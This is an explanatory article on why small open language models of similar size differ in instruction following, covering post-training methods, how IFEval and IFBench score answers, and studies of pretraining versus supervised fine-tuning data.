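# Why instruction-following robustness varies between similarly sized open models

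## Instruction following and how far models of one size differ

Instruction following is a language model's ability to produce what its users and developers ask for, including the requested length, format and wording. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Small open models have roughly 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Anyone can download their weights, and many run on a laptop or a phone.

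Models of nearly equal size differ widely in how well they follow instructions. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tested seven models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on IFEval, the most widely used test of instruction following, and scores ranged from 71.4 to 87.8 per cent. Robustness requires more than a good score on one test. A robust model follows instructions consistently when the constraints are new, when the wording changes and when two messages conflict.

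### From base model to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, code and papers. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. Given a request for a haiku, it may well continue with a second request, because the web contains lists of requests. Many developers add midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on a smaller, selected mixture that often contains questions and answers.

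Olmo 3 is a useful case because it is fully open. The Allen Institute for AI published its data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the weights. The 7-billion-parameter version was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in midtraining and 50 billion in a stage for handling long documents. The developers deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the midtraining mixture, so even the "base" model had already been trained on instructions with answers.

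Post-training is everything that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to instructions. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.15 million prompts at this stage for the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which answers without reasoning at length first. About 137,000 of those prompts were written to teach the model to follow precise constraints.

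Preference tuning trains a model to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The Olmo 3 team used about 260,000 prompts for preference tuning. For part of this data, they used a 32-billion-parameter model to generate the better answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model to generate the worse one, relying on the difference in ability between the two models.

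In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes its own answers instead of learning from example answers. A program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In mathematics, the program compares the result with a known solution. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to constraints and calls this version IF-RLVR. Each constraint has its own checking function, and the reward for an answer is a weighted sum over the constraints it meets.

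Training recipes vary even between models from one developer, Liquid AI, which builds models for phones and laptops. *Introducing LFM2.5* lists SFT, preference tuning and several stages of reinforcement learning for a model of 1.2 billion parameters. The model card (the page a developer publishes with the weights) for a larger model, *LFM2.5-2.6B*, does not list preference tuning. It describes two rounds of SFT, after which the company trains specialist teacher models, distils them into one model, and finishes with reinforcement learning inside the software that runs AI agents.

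### System messages, user messages and chat templates

An assistant receives its input as messages, each with a role. The system message comes first and contains the developer's standing instructions, such as to answer only questions about a shop's orders. User messages contain the user's requests, and assistant messages contain the model's earlier replies.

A model takes a single sequence of tokens as input, so software joins these messages into one text using markup called the chat template. In the LFM2.5-2.6B template, as in many others, one marker opens each turn and names the role, and another closes it. The text ends just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the most probable continuation is an answer. Because this model always reasons before answering, its template also adds a tag that begins the reasoning.

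Model families use different chat templates, and some lacked a system role until recently. Google DeepMind lists native support for the system role among the new features of Gemma 4, its family of open models. This support only separates the system message from the user's message in the template. Whether the model gives the system message priority depends on training.

### Four abilities under one name

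Instruction following, in its narrowest sense, means meeting constraints that the prompt states explicitly, such as keeping a summary under fifty words or writing an email without the word "unfortunately". A constraint is a requirement that a tester can check separately from the task itself. Most instruction-following scores that developers publish cover constraints that code can check.

Unfamiliar kinds of constraint are harder to meet. A model that has been trained on word limits thousands of times may never have had to keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. That ratio is one of the 58 constraint types in IFBench, a 300-prompt test that Pyatkin and colleagues built from types absent from IFEval.

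Robustness also includes following an instruction consistently when it is reworded. "Use at most fifty words" and "fifty words is the limit" mean the same thing, and a dependable model treats them alike. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced IFEval, varies the wording from prompt to prompt because, with a single fixed phrasing, a tester cannot tell whether a model is good at the instruction or only at that phrasing. This makes the average fairer, but it does not show whether a model that obeys one request would still obey it in other words.

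Ranking the system message above the user's is a separate matter from these. If the developer has told the shop's assistant to discuss only purchases and a customer asks for a poem about cats, the assistant can't obey the customer without disobeying the developer. IFEval offers no evidence on such cases because its prompts were filtered to remove conflicting instructions.

### How IFEval scores an answer

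IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one or more constraints drawn from 25 types. The types fall into nine groups, including keywords, length, letter case, punctuation and how an answer begins or ends. To write the prompts, Zhou and colleagues appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to a basic task. They used a language model to find illogical combinations, removed those, and used a model to rephrase the rest. They then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

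A short program checks whether an answer meets a constraint. Let *f(r, c)* be 1 if answer *r* meets constraint *c* and 0 if it does not. The strict criterion uses *f(r, c)* itself. The loose criterion is 1 if *f(t(r), c)* is 1 for at least one of eight versions *t(r)* of the answer. These are the original and the seven versions made by applying one or more of three edits: removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic type, removing the first line, and removing the last line. The loose criterion is meant to keep an answer from failing only because it opens with "Sure, here it is" or puts a required phrase in bold.

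Each criterion gives two percentages. The instruction-level score is the share of all constraints met, and the prompt-level score is the share of prompts whose answer met every constraint.

An invented example shows how much the four scores can differ. The prompt asks for a note thanking a neighbour for watering the plants, with no commas, at least 20 words, and the exact phrase "See you on Sunday." at the end. The model's answer has three lines. The first is "Sure, here is your note:" and the second is "Thank you for watering my plants while I was away. They look better than when I left." The third is the closing phrase in bold, with two asterisks on each side.

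| Constraint | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| No commas | Fails: there is a comma after "Sure" | Passes without the first line |
| At least 20 words | Passes: 26 words | Passes |
| Ends with the exact phrase | Fails: the answer ends in asterisks | Passes without the asterisks |

Under the strict criterion, the answer meets one of three constraints, so it scores 33.3 per cent at instruction level and 0 at prompt level. Under the loose criterion, it scores 100 per cent at both levels. The average of the four scores is 58.3 per cent. The program does not check whether the note is good or whether it thanks anyone.

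The loose criterion can also pass answers that break an instruction. If the prompt had asked for at most 25 words, this 26-word answer would have broken the limit but still passed once its first line was removed. Zhou and colleagues warn of this problem with word counts, so they treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

The choice among the four scores also matters for real models. In the original tests, GPT-4 scored 76.9 at strict prompt level and 85.4 at loose instruction level, while Google's PaLM 2 S scored 43.1 and 59.1. Switching from the first measure to the second raised GPT-4's score by 8.5 points and PaLM 2 S's by 16, with no change in the models' answers.

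### The spread among 7B and 8B models

Scores from different developers are hard to compare because one may report a strict prompt-level figure and another an average. The Olmo 3 comparison largely avoids this problem because Ettinger and colleagues ran every model through their own evaluation suite. They averaged the scores over three runs.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 VL 8B Instruct | 87.8 | 34.0 |
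| Qwen 3 8B | 86.3 | 29.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 85.6 | 32.3 |
| Granite 3.3 8B Instruct | 77.5 | 22.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.4 | 28.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 72.2 | 26.7 |
| Apertus 8B Instruct | 71.4 | 22.1 |

On IFEval the models form two groups, with Granite in between. Apertus fails more than twice as often as Qwen 3 VL (28.6% versus 12.2%). The small differences in the table are not meaningful. With 541 prompts, a prompt-level score near 86 has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of prompts alone, so Qwen 3 8B and Olmo 3 are effectively tied. The 16-point gap between Apertus and Qwen 3 VL is much too large to be explained by this error.

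General ability does not explain the ranking. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 77.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and Olmo 3 scored 69.1, but Olmo 3 leads by 12 points on IFEval. Age explains part of the ranking. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 are the same size and come from the same institute, and the newer model is 13 points ahead. But Apertus, which like Olmo 3 dates from 2025, trails it by 14 points.

These results call for some caution because the Olmo team was scoring its own model alongside the others and had used IFEval to guide development. The team kept IFBench as an unseen test, and Olmo 3 came second there, so its standing does not rest only on familiarity with IFEval. All the IFBench scores are low, between 22.1 and 34.0, and the order is somewhat different. Granite leads Qwen 2.5 by 4 points on IFEval but trails it by 6 on IFBench, though there are too few prompts to be sure of either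 gap.

### Small models in late 2026

IFEval scores have risen quickly. In the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), the second-best of the 7B models compared averaged 48.5 over the four IFEval scores. Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B, with about a sixth of the parameters, later reached 86.2 on the same average, according to the model description on Ollama, a service for running open models locally. Some models of similar size scored much lower in that comparison, including Gemma 3 1B at 63.3 and Llama 3.2 1B at 52.4.

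Newer models are close to the top of the scale. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), published on 27 October, reports these results for its own new model and five others:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 | 96.7 | 73.0 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 | 95.4 | 60.5 |
| MiniCPM5 2B | 2.5 | 87.8 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4.7 | 92.5 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 | 90.0 | 44.6 |
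| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.7 | 92.1 | 48.8 |

The models' IFEval scores now lie within 9 points of one another, while their IFBench scores span 35 points. IFEval has therefore become too easy to show most of the differences between small models. The smallest model in the table leads on both tests, but Liquid AI concedes that larger models still do better on knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5 9B scored 80.4 and LFM3-1.7B scored 63.4.

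The amount of pretraining text does not explain the lead either. Liquid AI trained LFM3-1.7B on 22 trillion tokens and the lower-scoring LFM2.5-2.6B on about 34 trillion. The company also changed the architecture, data mixture and post-training between the two models, so comparing them cannot show which change caused the lead.

These are a vendor's measurements of its competitors, but the Qwen results can be compared with Qwen's own. Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, reports 91.5 on IFEval and 64.5 on IFBench for the 9B model, and 89.8 and 59.2 for the 4B. The two companies' scores are nearly the same on IFEval but far apart on IFBench. The Gemma 4 E4B results can't be checked against its model card, because Google DeepMind gives neither score there.

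Whether two models are the same size also depends on which parameters are counted. Gemma E4B has 8 billion parameters in total, but a large part of them sit in tables used only for quick lookups, and Google DeepMind counts 4.5 billion as effective. The model is comparable to Qwen3.5 9B by total parameters and to Qwen3.5 4B by effective parameters.

Even so, models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in instruction following. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge* reports IFEval scores for two models of 4.7 billion parameters that accept images as well as text. Qwen3.5-4B scored 86.2 and InternVL 3.5 4B scored 35.4.

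### Four explanations

Researchers can look for the cause of such gaps in four places. One possible explanation is that pretraining determines most of what later training can bring out, so two models of equal size may start post-training with very different potential to improve.

According to the instruction-data explanation, similarly sized models follow instructions differently because their developers choose different examples for SFT. When Ettinger and colleagues added constraint-following examples to a basic mixture for OLMo 2, its IFEval score rose from 61.7 to 74.1.

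Another explanation is that the differences come mainly from preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model fits the reinforcement-learning half of this explanation, since its IFEval score went from 81.7 after SFT to 82.0 after preference tuning and 85.6 after RLVR.

According to the measurement explanation, much of the gap comes from how testers prompt and score the models. Published IFBench scores for Qwen3.5 4B alone range from 33.5, in one of Liquid AI's comparisons, to the 59.2 that Qwen reports.

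## The view that pretraining sets the limit

If post-training can only bring out what a model learned in pretraining, better examples or rewards will help a weaker base model only up to a point.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that created IFEval, gave the view its best-known form in *LIMA*. They called it the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means post-training.

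This view holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On the web, a question may be followed by a joke, another question or a careful answer, and post-training makes the careful answer the usual one. Zhou and colleagues therefore predicted that if post-training mostly teaches a style, a small set of examples should be enough.

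Many of IFEval's constraints concern format, such as letter case or how an answer ends. The hypothesis attributes format to post-training, so, read literally, it suggests that post-training causes the gaps between small models. Anyone who thinks pretraining sets the limit also has to assume that following these constraints takes ability. To end a forty-word answer on a given phrase, a model has to keep count and steer towards the phrase while still making sense. A few examples may not teach a model to do this if it can't already.

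To test their prediction, Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, on 1,000 examples, with no preference tuning or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote or edited the rest. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with other models' answers on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and they tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples. The researchers also checked 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt.

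LIMA also reports experiments on a 7B LLaMA model, which are more relevant to small models. Helpfulness ratings, which ChatGPT assigned on a six-point scale, levelled off as the number of Stack Exchange examples grew up to 16-fold, which this view predicts. But the choice of examples did matter, since filtering the same source for quality and style raised the rating by half a point.

Adding 30 conversations to the 65B model's training data cut its failures in live dialogue from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Zhou and colleagues saw this as a sign that the model had already learned to converse during pretraining. The result also means that two developers who start from the same base model can get very different assistants by training on slightly different data.

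None of these tests used constraints that a program can check. Zhou and colleagues also conceded that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, because an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often lead to a weak answer. Their results show that a few examples can make a typical answer good, which is a lower standard than following instructions consistently.

### Training on answers alone

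Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed even more from post-training in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. Ordinary SFT minimises the average of −log *p*(answer | instruction), which makes each example answer more probable given its instruction. In what they called response tuning, they took 1,030 instructions with good answers from the LIMA dataset, replaced every instruction with an empty string, and minimised −log *p*(answer | empty string).

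They also tried training on a single narrow task, such as writing poems from titles. They compared every model with a version of the same base model trained on the LIMA instructions and answers together. A language model judged which model's answer was better, with a correction for length, and a win rate of 50 per cent would mean equal quality.

| Training | Llama 2 7B: wins (%) | OLMo 7B, February 2024: wins (%) |
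|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Answers only | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Maths word problems only | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems only | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Chess games only | 2.1 | 6.3 |

A further test suggests why response tuning works. Hewitt and colleagues gave each base model an instruction and compared the probability it assigned to the proper answer with the probability it assigned to an answer to some other instruction. The proper answer was more probable 80.4 per cent of the time for base Llama 2 and 77.4 per cent of the time for the instruction-tuned version. The base model had therefore already learned which answers belong to which instructions, but it rarely produced them because it assigned even higher probabilities to other kinds of text. Response tuning makes answers in general more probable, and the model's existing knowledge then makes the right answer more probable than the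 others.

Hewitt and colleagues even got some instruction following from a base model without further training, by using three rules to adjust its probabilities at each token. One rule makes stopping more likely as the answer grows, another penalises repetition, and the third shifts the probabilities of 15 particular words. With these rules, Llama 2 won 24.4 per cent of its comparisons.

This is good evidence that pretraining teaches a model what counts as an answer to an instruction, but weaker evidence about how precisely the model follows one. The comparison model had learned from only 1,030 examples, so 43 per cent is a good result against a weak comparison. The models trained on maths problems also often ended unrelated answers with four hash signs and a number, the marker that closes each solution in that dataset. A judge of overall quality might overlook this, but it would break any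 constraint on how an answer ends.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that such experiments show only that superficial methods work to a certain degree, and leave open how much of post-training is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that the superficial alignment hypothesis lacks precise definitions of "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats".

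Some supporters of the hypothesis show that a model needs few examples, others that training has to change few parameters, and others that a good prompt is enough. The original hypothesis is also vague about whether a word limit counts as a format or as a test of capability, which matters for instruction following. The 2026 paper offers a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

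### One recipe on successive checkpoints

LIMA and the response-tuning experiments varied post-training to see how little was enough. Testing whether pretraining sets a limit requires keeping post-training fixed and varying the base model instead. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) did this with Olmo 3 7B, applying the same SFT and then the same reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different points in its pretraining.

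The model had to write a procedure for reaching a goal, such as selling a share in a jointly owned flat, using a list of resources and a required number of steps. An 8-billion-parameter judge model then looked for any critical failure, meaning an error or omission that would prevent someone from reaching the goal. One example is leaving out a compulsory 30-day wait before the sale. The score is the percentage of procedures without such a failure. On a sample of 200 procedures, the judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 80.5 per cent of the time.

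SFT added between 3.39 and 5.36 points, whichever checkpoint it started from. Reinforcement learning added 3.56 points to the checkpoint 10 per cent of the way through pretraining and 20.33 points to the final one. Chang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies abilities from pretraining, while SFT mainly shapes surface behaviour. This fits how reinforcement learning works, because it can reinforce only answers that the model produces, and a weak checkpoint produces few valid procedures.

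Memorisation could also explain the gain, because Chang and colleagues took the goals from how-to pages on the web, and later checkpoints had been trained on more web text. To test this, they gave the 7B model extra training in which some source pages appeared up to ten times. It scored at most 3.3 points higher on procedures from the repeated pages than on procedures from pages left out of that training, so memorisation is unlikely to account for most of a 20-point gain.

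This is the best-controlled evidence for the view, but writing a valid procedure is a different task from following constraints. It depends heavily on knowing how things are done, which one would expect pretraining to teach. The required number of steps is the part of the task most like an IFEval constraint. Across five Olmo training runs, formatting errors, including wrong step counts, fell early in pretraining and soon levelled off, while the procedures kept improving. If other simple constraints behave like step counts, more pretraining would barely improve how well models follow them.

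The experiment also varied only how far a single pretraining run had gone. Different 7B models differ in their data and architecture as well, and the experiment did not test how much those differences matter.

### Instruction data before post-training

Pretraining is getting harder to separate from post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining mixture of 100 billion tokens included 1.1 billion tokens of SFT data from Tülu 3, an earlier post-training recipe from the same institute. Another 5 billion came from Flan, a collection that recasts existing language tasks as instructions. The two sources contained about 16 million documents, more than seven times the number of prompts in the later SFT stage for Olmo 3 Instruct. Written-out reasoning accounted for a further 8 per cent of the midtraining tokens, and synthetic questions and answers for 14 per cent.

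Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a similar approach for a 3-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face added instruction and reasoning datasets to the mixture in the last stage of pretraining, after 10 trillion tokens. Before SFT, it then trained the model on 35 billion tokens of reasoning examples four times over, for a total of about 140 billion tokens, compared with about 8 billion in SFT.

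Hugging Face used a chat template for the reasoning examples. Ettinger and colleagues tried including a chat template's special markers in midtraining, but the base model then printed them in its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer read the answers. The team kept the instruction data but separated the messages with blank lines instead of the markers.

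To measure the effect of including instruction and reasoning data early, Ettinger and colleagues trained one version of the mixture without it, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The average on their base-model tests was 48.8 without this data and 50.7 with it. They removed both kinds of data together, so we can't tell how much each contributed, and the tests covered knowledge, mathematics and code, not constraints. They also applied SFT to models trained on successive candidate mixtures. The average score after SFT rose from 35.2 for the first mixture to 37.3 for the last, so at least some of the improvement in midtraining survived later training.

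The term "base model" is loose. One 7B base model may have learned from millions of instructions with answers, and another only from those found on the web. If the two still differ widely in how robustly they follow instructions after the same post-training, the cause could be instruction data that one developer added earlier, even though the result seems to support the pretraining view.

Hewitt and colleagues had no guarantee that Llama 2's pretraining data was free of deliberately added instructions, so they repeated their experiments on the February 2024 OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally included any, and got similar results. Outsiders can't make the same check on a model whose developer publishes only the weights.

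### Base models that fail at the format

The main objection to this view is that if base models had already learned to follow instructions, they should do so when simply prompted, but they often fail even to produce the requested format.

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, asked models to decide cases such as loan applications under stated rules. Each answer had to be in JSON and cite the rules behind the decision. Base Qwen3 8B failed to give valid output in 68.3 per cent of 480 attempts. Two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and the much larger DeepSeek V3, failed in 0.2 per cent of 960 combined attempts. Chun and Elkins conclude that instruction tuning is necessary for this kind of rule-following.

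The gap is very large, but it is between different models. The comparison did not include an instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B, so it can't show how much post-training changes any one model. There is also some doubt about which weights Chun and Elkins tested. They describe the model as pretrained but name it only as Qwen3 8B, which they accessed through a text-completion service. Qwen publishes the base weights as Qwen3-8B-Base.

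The prompt may explain some of the failures too. Chun and Elkins described the JSON fields without giving a worked example. Chang and colleagues included examples in their prompts, and their base checkpoints learned to produce the right number of steps early in pretraining.

The result is still compatible with the pretraining view. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, models learn format in post-training, so base models should often get the format wrong. Base Llama 2 won only 2.4 per cent of its comparisons, even though it usually assigned a higher probability to the proper answer than to an unrelated one.

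This defence weakens the view considerably, however. A robust model has to produce the requested form almost every time. If post-training makes a model this reliable, differences in post-training could easily explain why one finished model is more reliable than another.

### What the view predicts

Applying one post-training recipe to several base models of the same size would test this view. If pretraining sets the limit, their scores should remain spread out afterwards rather than converge. With longer training on the same recipe, each model's score should level off at a different point, and changing the base model should affect scores more than changing the recipe. If instruction following behaves like procedure writing, SFT should add about the same amount to every model's score, while reinforcement learning should add most to the strongest model's.

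Defenders of this view also need to say in advance which property of a base model sets the limit. General knowledge is a poor candidate, as the comparison of Qwen 2.5 7B with Olmo 3 7B showed. Pyatkin and colleagues ran one test of this kind by applying IF-RLVR to several base models. Such tests are easiest to interpret with fully open models, because anyone can check how much instruction data each base model was already trained on.

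## The view that instruction data decides

Supporters of the instruction-data view attribute most of the gap between small models to how many SFT examples they were trained on and how many kinds of task and constraint those examples include.

One can test this view by training the same base model on different examples, as the Allen Institute for AI did while developing Tülu 3, its 2024 post-training recipe. Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.3 on IFEval after SFT on the institute's previous mixture and 72.8 after SFT on the new one. That 30-point difference is nearly twice the spread among the seven models in the Olmo 3 comparison, and it came before any preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

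### How developers make constraint data

SFT trains a model to imitate correct answers. For constraints, developers can produce these answers automatically because a program can check them. They take an ordinary prompt, such as a request to explain how bicycle gears work, and add constraints, such as writing exactly three paragraphs and not using the word "chain". A language model writes one or more answers, and the developers keep those that pass the program's check.

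Tülu 3 is an early example of large-scale constraint data. Its developers wrote 33 sample instructions by hand, one or two for each of IFEval's 25 constraint types. They gave GPT-4o one sample at a time, with a short description of an imaginary person, and asked for a new instruction in the same style. Varying the person keeps GPT-4o from repeating the same few requests. This produced 29,980 instructions with answers, about 3 per cent of the SFT mixture.

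This small share had a large effect. When the developers removed all the data they had built from imaginary people, the IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6. This also removed some mathematics and programming examples, but they probably explain little of the drop, since leaving out all the mathematics data lowered the score by only about 2 points.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took prompts from the Tülu 3 mixture and added constraints from the set that Pyatkin and colleagues had published. They also generated new prompts from a different collection of personas. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote the answers, and the team kept only those that passed the checks.

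Filtering can remove a large part of what a model writes. For an experiment in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, researchers had a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model write ten answers to each of about 15,000 constraint prompts from Tülu 3. Removing wrong answers and duplicates left about 37,000 of the 150,000 answers.

The method biases the data in two ways. If every answer to a prompt fails, the prompt drops out, so the data leans towards constraints that the generating model could already meet. The data also covers only constraints that a program can check, which include a word limit but not a "friendly but not familiar" tone.

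### The Olmo 3 mixture ablation

To plan the SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues ran ablations, which are experiments that add or remove one ingredient to measure its effect. They fine-tuned the institute's previous model, OLMo 2, on a base mixture of 100,000 examples, then repeated the training with up to 100,000 examples of a single kind added.

| Data added to the base mixture | IFEval | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval+ (code) | Average of eight tests |
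|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 30.1 | 23.2 | 29.0 |
| Instruction following | 74.1 | 42.2 | 14.6 | 30.7 |
| Flan (language tasks) | 60.3 | 34.7 | 21.3 | 30.3 |
| Aya (multilingual) | 60.3 | 31.4 | 21.3 | 29.1 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 59.7 | 32.2 | 23.2 | 30.9 |
| Code | 57.3 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 28.7 |
| Science | 57.3 | 34.9 | 20.7 | 29.4 |
| Safety | 56.0 | 28.2 | 14.0 | 27.0 |
| Mathematics | 54.0 | 39.7 | 18.3 | 29.3 |

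Every addition made the training set larger, but only the instruction-following data raised the IFEval score. This is strong evidence that improvement depends on what the added examples cover, not just on how many there are. With the same base model and starting mixture, the best and worst additions differed by 20 points.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. A score near 60 has a standard error of about 2 points, and Ettinger and colleagues count IFEval among the tests whose results vary most from run to run. The losses from Flan, Aya and WildChat are too small to mean much. The 7.7-point loss from mathematics and the 12.4-point gain from instruction-following data are harder to dismiss as noise.

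Flan may have had little effect partly because OLMo 2 had already been trained on it. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists Flan among the sources used in OLMo 2's midtraining. The ablation therefore measures what each dataset adds to a base model already trained on some instruction data.

Instruction-following data also affected other skills. GSM8K scores rose by 12 points, more than with the mathematics data. The model may have learned to state its answer in the expected form, since its score on MATH, a harder test, rose by only 1.3 points. Coding scores fell by 8.6 points, so a developer who cares most about code might reasonably accept a lower IFEval score.

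Ettinger and colleagues ran a similar ablation for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering. The base mixture was 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a collection of mathematics, code and science problems with written-out reasoning. The model scored 35.7 on IFEval. Adding instruction-following data raised the score to 70.4, and adding ordinary conversations raised it to 48.8.

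In the two ablations, safety data lowered the Instruct mixture's score by 5.7 points but raised the Think mixture's by 5.2. One possible reason is that the Instruct mixture was already varied, so a large block of safety examples diluted it, while the Think mixture consisted of technical problems, so almost any ordinary request added variety. The effect of a dataset therefore depends on what else is in the mixture.

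### Models tuned for mathematics or code

These results suggest that a small model tuned mainly for mathematics or code will follow instructions worse than expected from its general ability. Ettinger and colleagues tested several such 7-billion-parameter models. OpenReasoning Nemotron scored 94.6 on MATH and 42.5 on IFEval, and OpenThinker3 scored 94.5 and 51.7. Olmo 3 Think, measured just after SFT, had a similar MATH score of 94.4 but scored 77.9 on IFEval. Its SFT data included about 359,000 constraint prompts, roughly 16 per cent of the total.

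The models also differ in their base models and the rest of their training, so the comparison can't prove that the data caused the gap. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), a study by a post-training team at the Chinese company ZTE, reports a more controlled experiment. The team fine-tuned the same base model, Qwen3 8B, on different data mixtures and compared the results with Qwen's own finished model, with its reasoning mode switched off.

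| SFT data on the Qwen3 8B base model | Examples | IFEval (strict, prompt level) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 100,000 | 76.5 |
| Code only | 100,000 | 79.1 |
| Other text only | 150,000 | 75.8 |
| Mixture of all three | 150,000 | 77.1 |
| Mixture with instruction-following examples added | not stated | 82.3 |
| Qwen's finished model | not stated | 82.6 |

Mixing the three kinds of data did not help, but adding instruction-following examples closed nearly all of the gap with Qwen's model. The damage from technical data is therefore reversible, at least on this test.

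The choice of mathematics examples also mattered. A model trained on the 100,000 longest examples scored 9.6 points higher than Qwen's model on a 2024 mathematics competition but 5.4 points lower on IFEval. Training instead on examples whose answers followed most predictably from their instructions reduced the gain in mathematics to 1.7 points and the IFEval deficit to 0.9.

The maths-only Qwen3 model still scored 76.5, while OLMo 2 scored 54.0 after the institute added mathematics to its mixture. The two teams used different data and scoring software, so the base models can explain only part of this difference. But it suggests that some base models need much less instruction data than others, which counts against the view that SFT data decides everything.

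### What developers put in their mixtures

For the final SFT mixture of Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues list the number of prompts from every source. Grouped by kind, they come to:

| Kind of data | Prompts | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems and logic puzzles | 470,454 | 21.9 |
| Code | 328,614 | 15.3 |
| General conversation | 309,538 | 14.4 |
| Mathematics | 269,937 | 12.5 |
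| Tool use | 227,579 | 10.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 136,833 | 6.4 |
| Safety | 110,295 | 5.1 |
| Science | 103,825 | 4.8 |
| Multilingual | 99,987 | 4.6 |
| Other | 95,050 | 4.4 |
| Total | 2,152,112 | 100 |

Reasoning, code, mathematics and science prompts together outnumber the precise-instruction prompts by more than eight to one. Code, mathematics and science each lowered IFEval in the ablation, yet the 7B model trained on this mixture scored 81.7 after SFT. A modest share of constraint data seems to be enough to offset a lot of technical data. However, the 6.4 per cent understates how much constraint data the model was trained on, because the team started this stage from Olmo 3 Think after its own SFT, which had already included the 359,000 constraint prompts.

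Few developers of small models give this much detail, and those who do use different categories. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports the SFT mixture for a family of open Portuguese models. "General instruction following" makes up 80.1 per cent of the mixture's roughly 874 million tokens, structured output 4.0 per cent, mathematics 3.1 per cent and code 0.3 per cent.

The shares of data that Tucano 2 and Olmo 3 devote to instruction following are not directly comparable. Tucano 2's share is twelve times as large, but its main category is a general one measured in tokens, whereas the Olmo 3 figure counts only prompts with precise constraints. The closest match in Tucano 2 may be structured output, where an answer has to fit a given format. ZTE's chosen mixture of 150,000 examples has no separate set for instruction following and consists of 29 per cent mathematics, 11 per cent code and 59 per cent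 other text.

It is usually hard to explain the gap between two small models by their data. Even when both developers publish a breakdown, one may leave out the most important figure, the number of examples with explicit constraints.

### Amount against quality

LIMA's success with 1,000 examples encouraged researchers to look for small, well-chosen subsets of larger datasets. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, proposed one way of choosing them. They start from a measure called instruction-following difficulty:

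IFD = perplexity of the answer given the instruction ÷ perplexity of the answer alone

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A low IFD means the instruction makes the answer much easier to predict. To score a candidate example, Han and Huang place it before five related instructions as a demonstration and measure how far the IFD of those instructions falls. They give more weight to instructions that are less similar to the candidate, so an example scores well only if it helps with more than near-copies of itself. They then take the highest-scoring examples, skipping any that closely resemble one already chosen.

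Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 10 per cent subsets of two public datasets, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM, gave better results on most tests than using all the data. With Alpaca-GPT4, for example, Llama scored 55.2 on GSM8K after training on the subset and 47.5 after training on the full dataset. GPT-4.1-mini, as judge, also preferred the answers of the models trained on the subsets in all four combinations of model and dataset.

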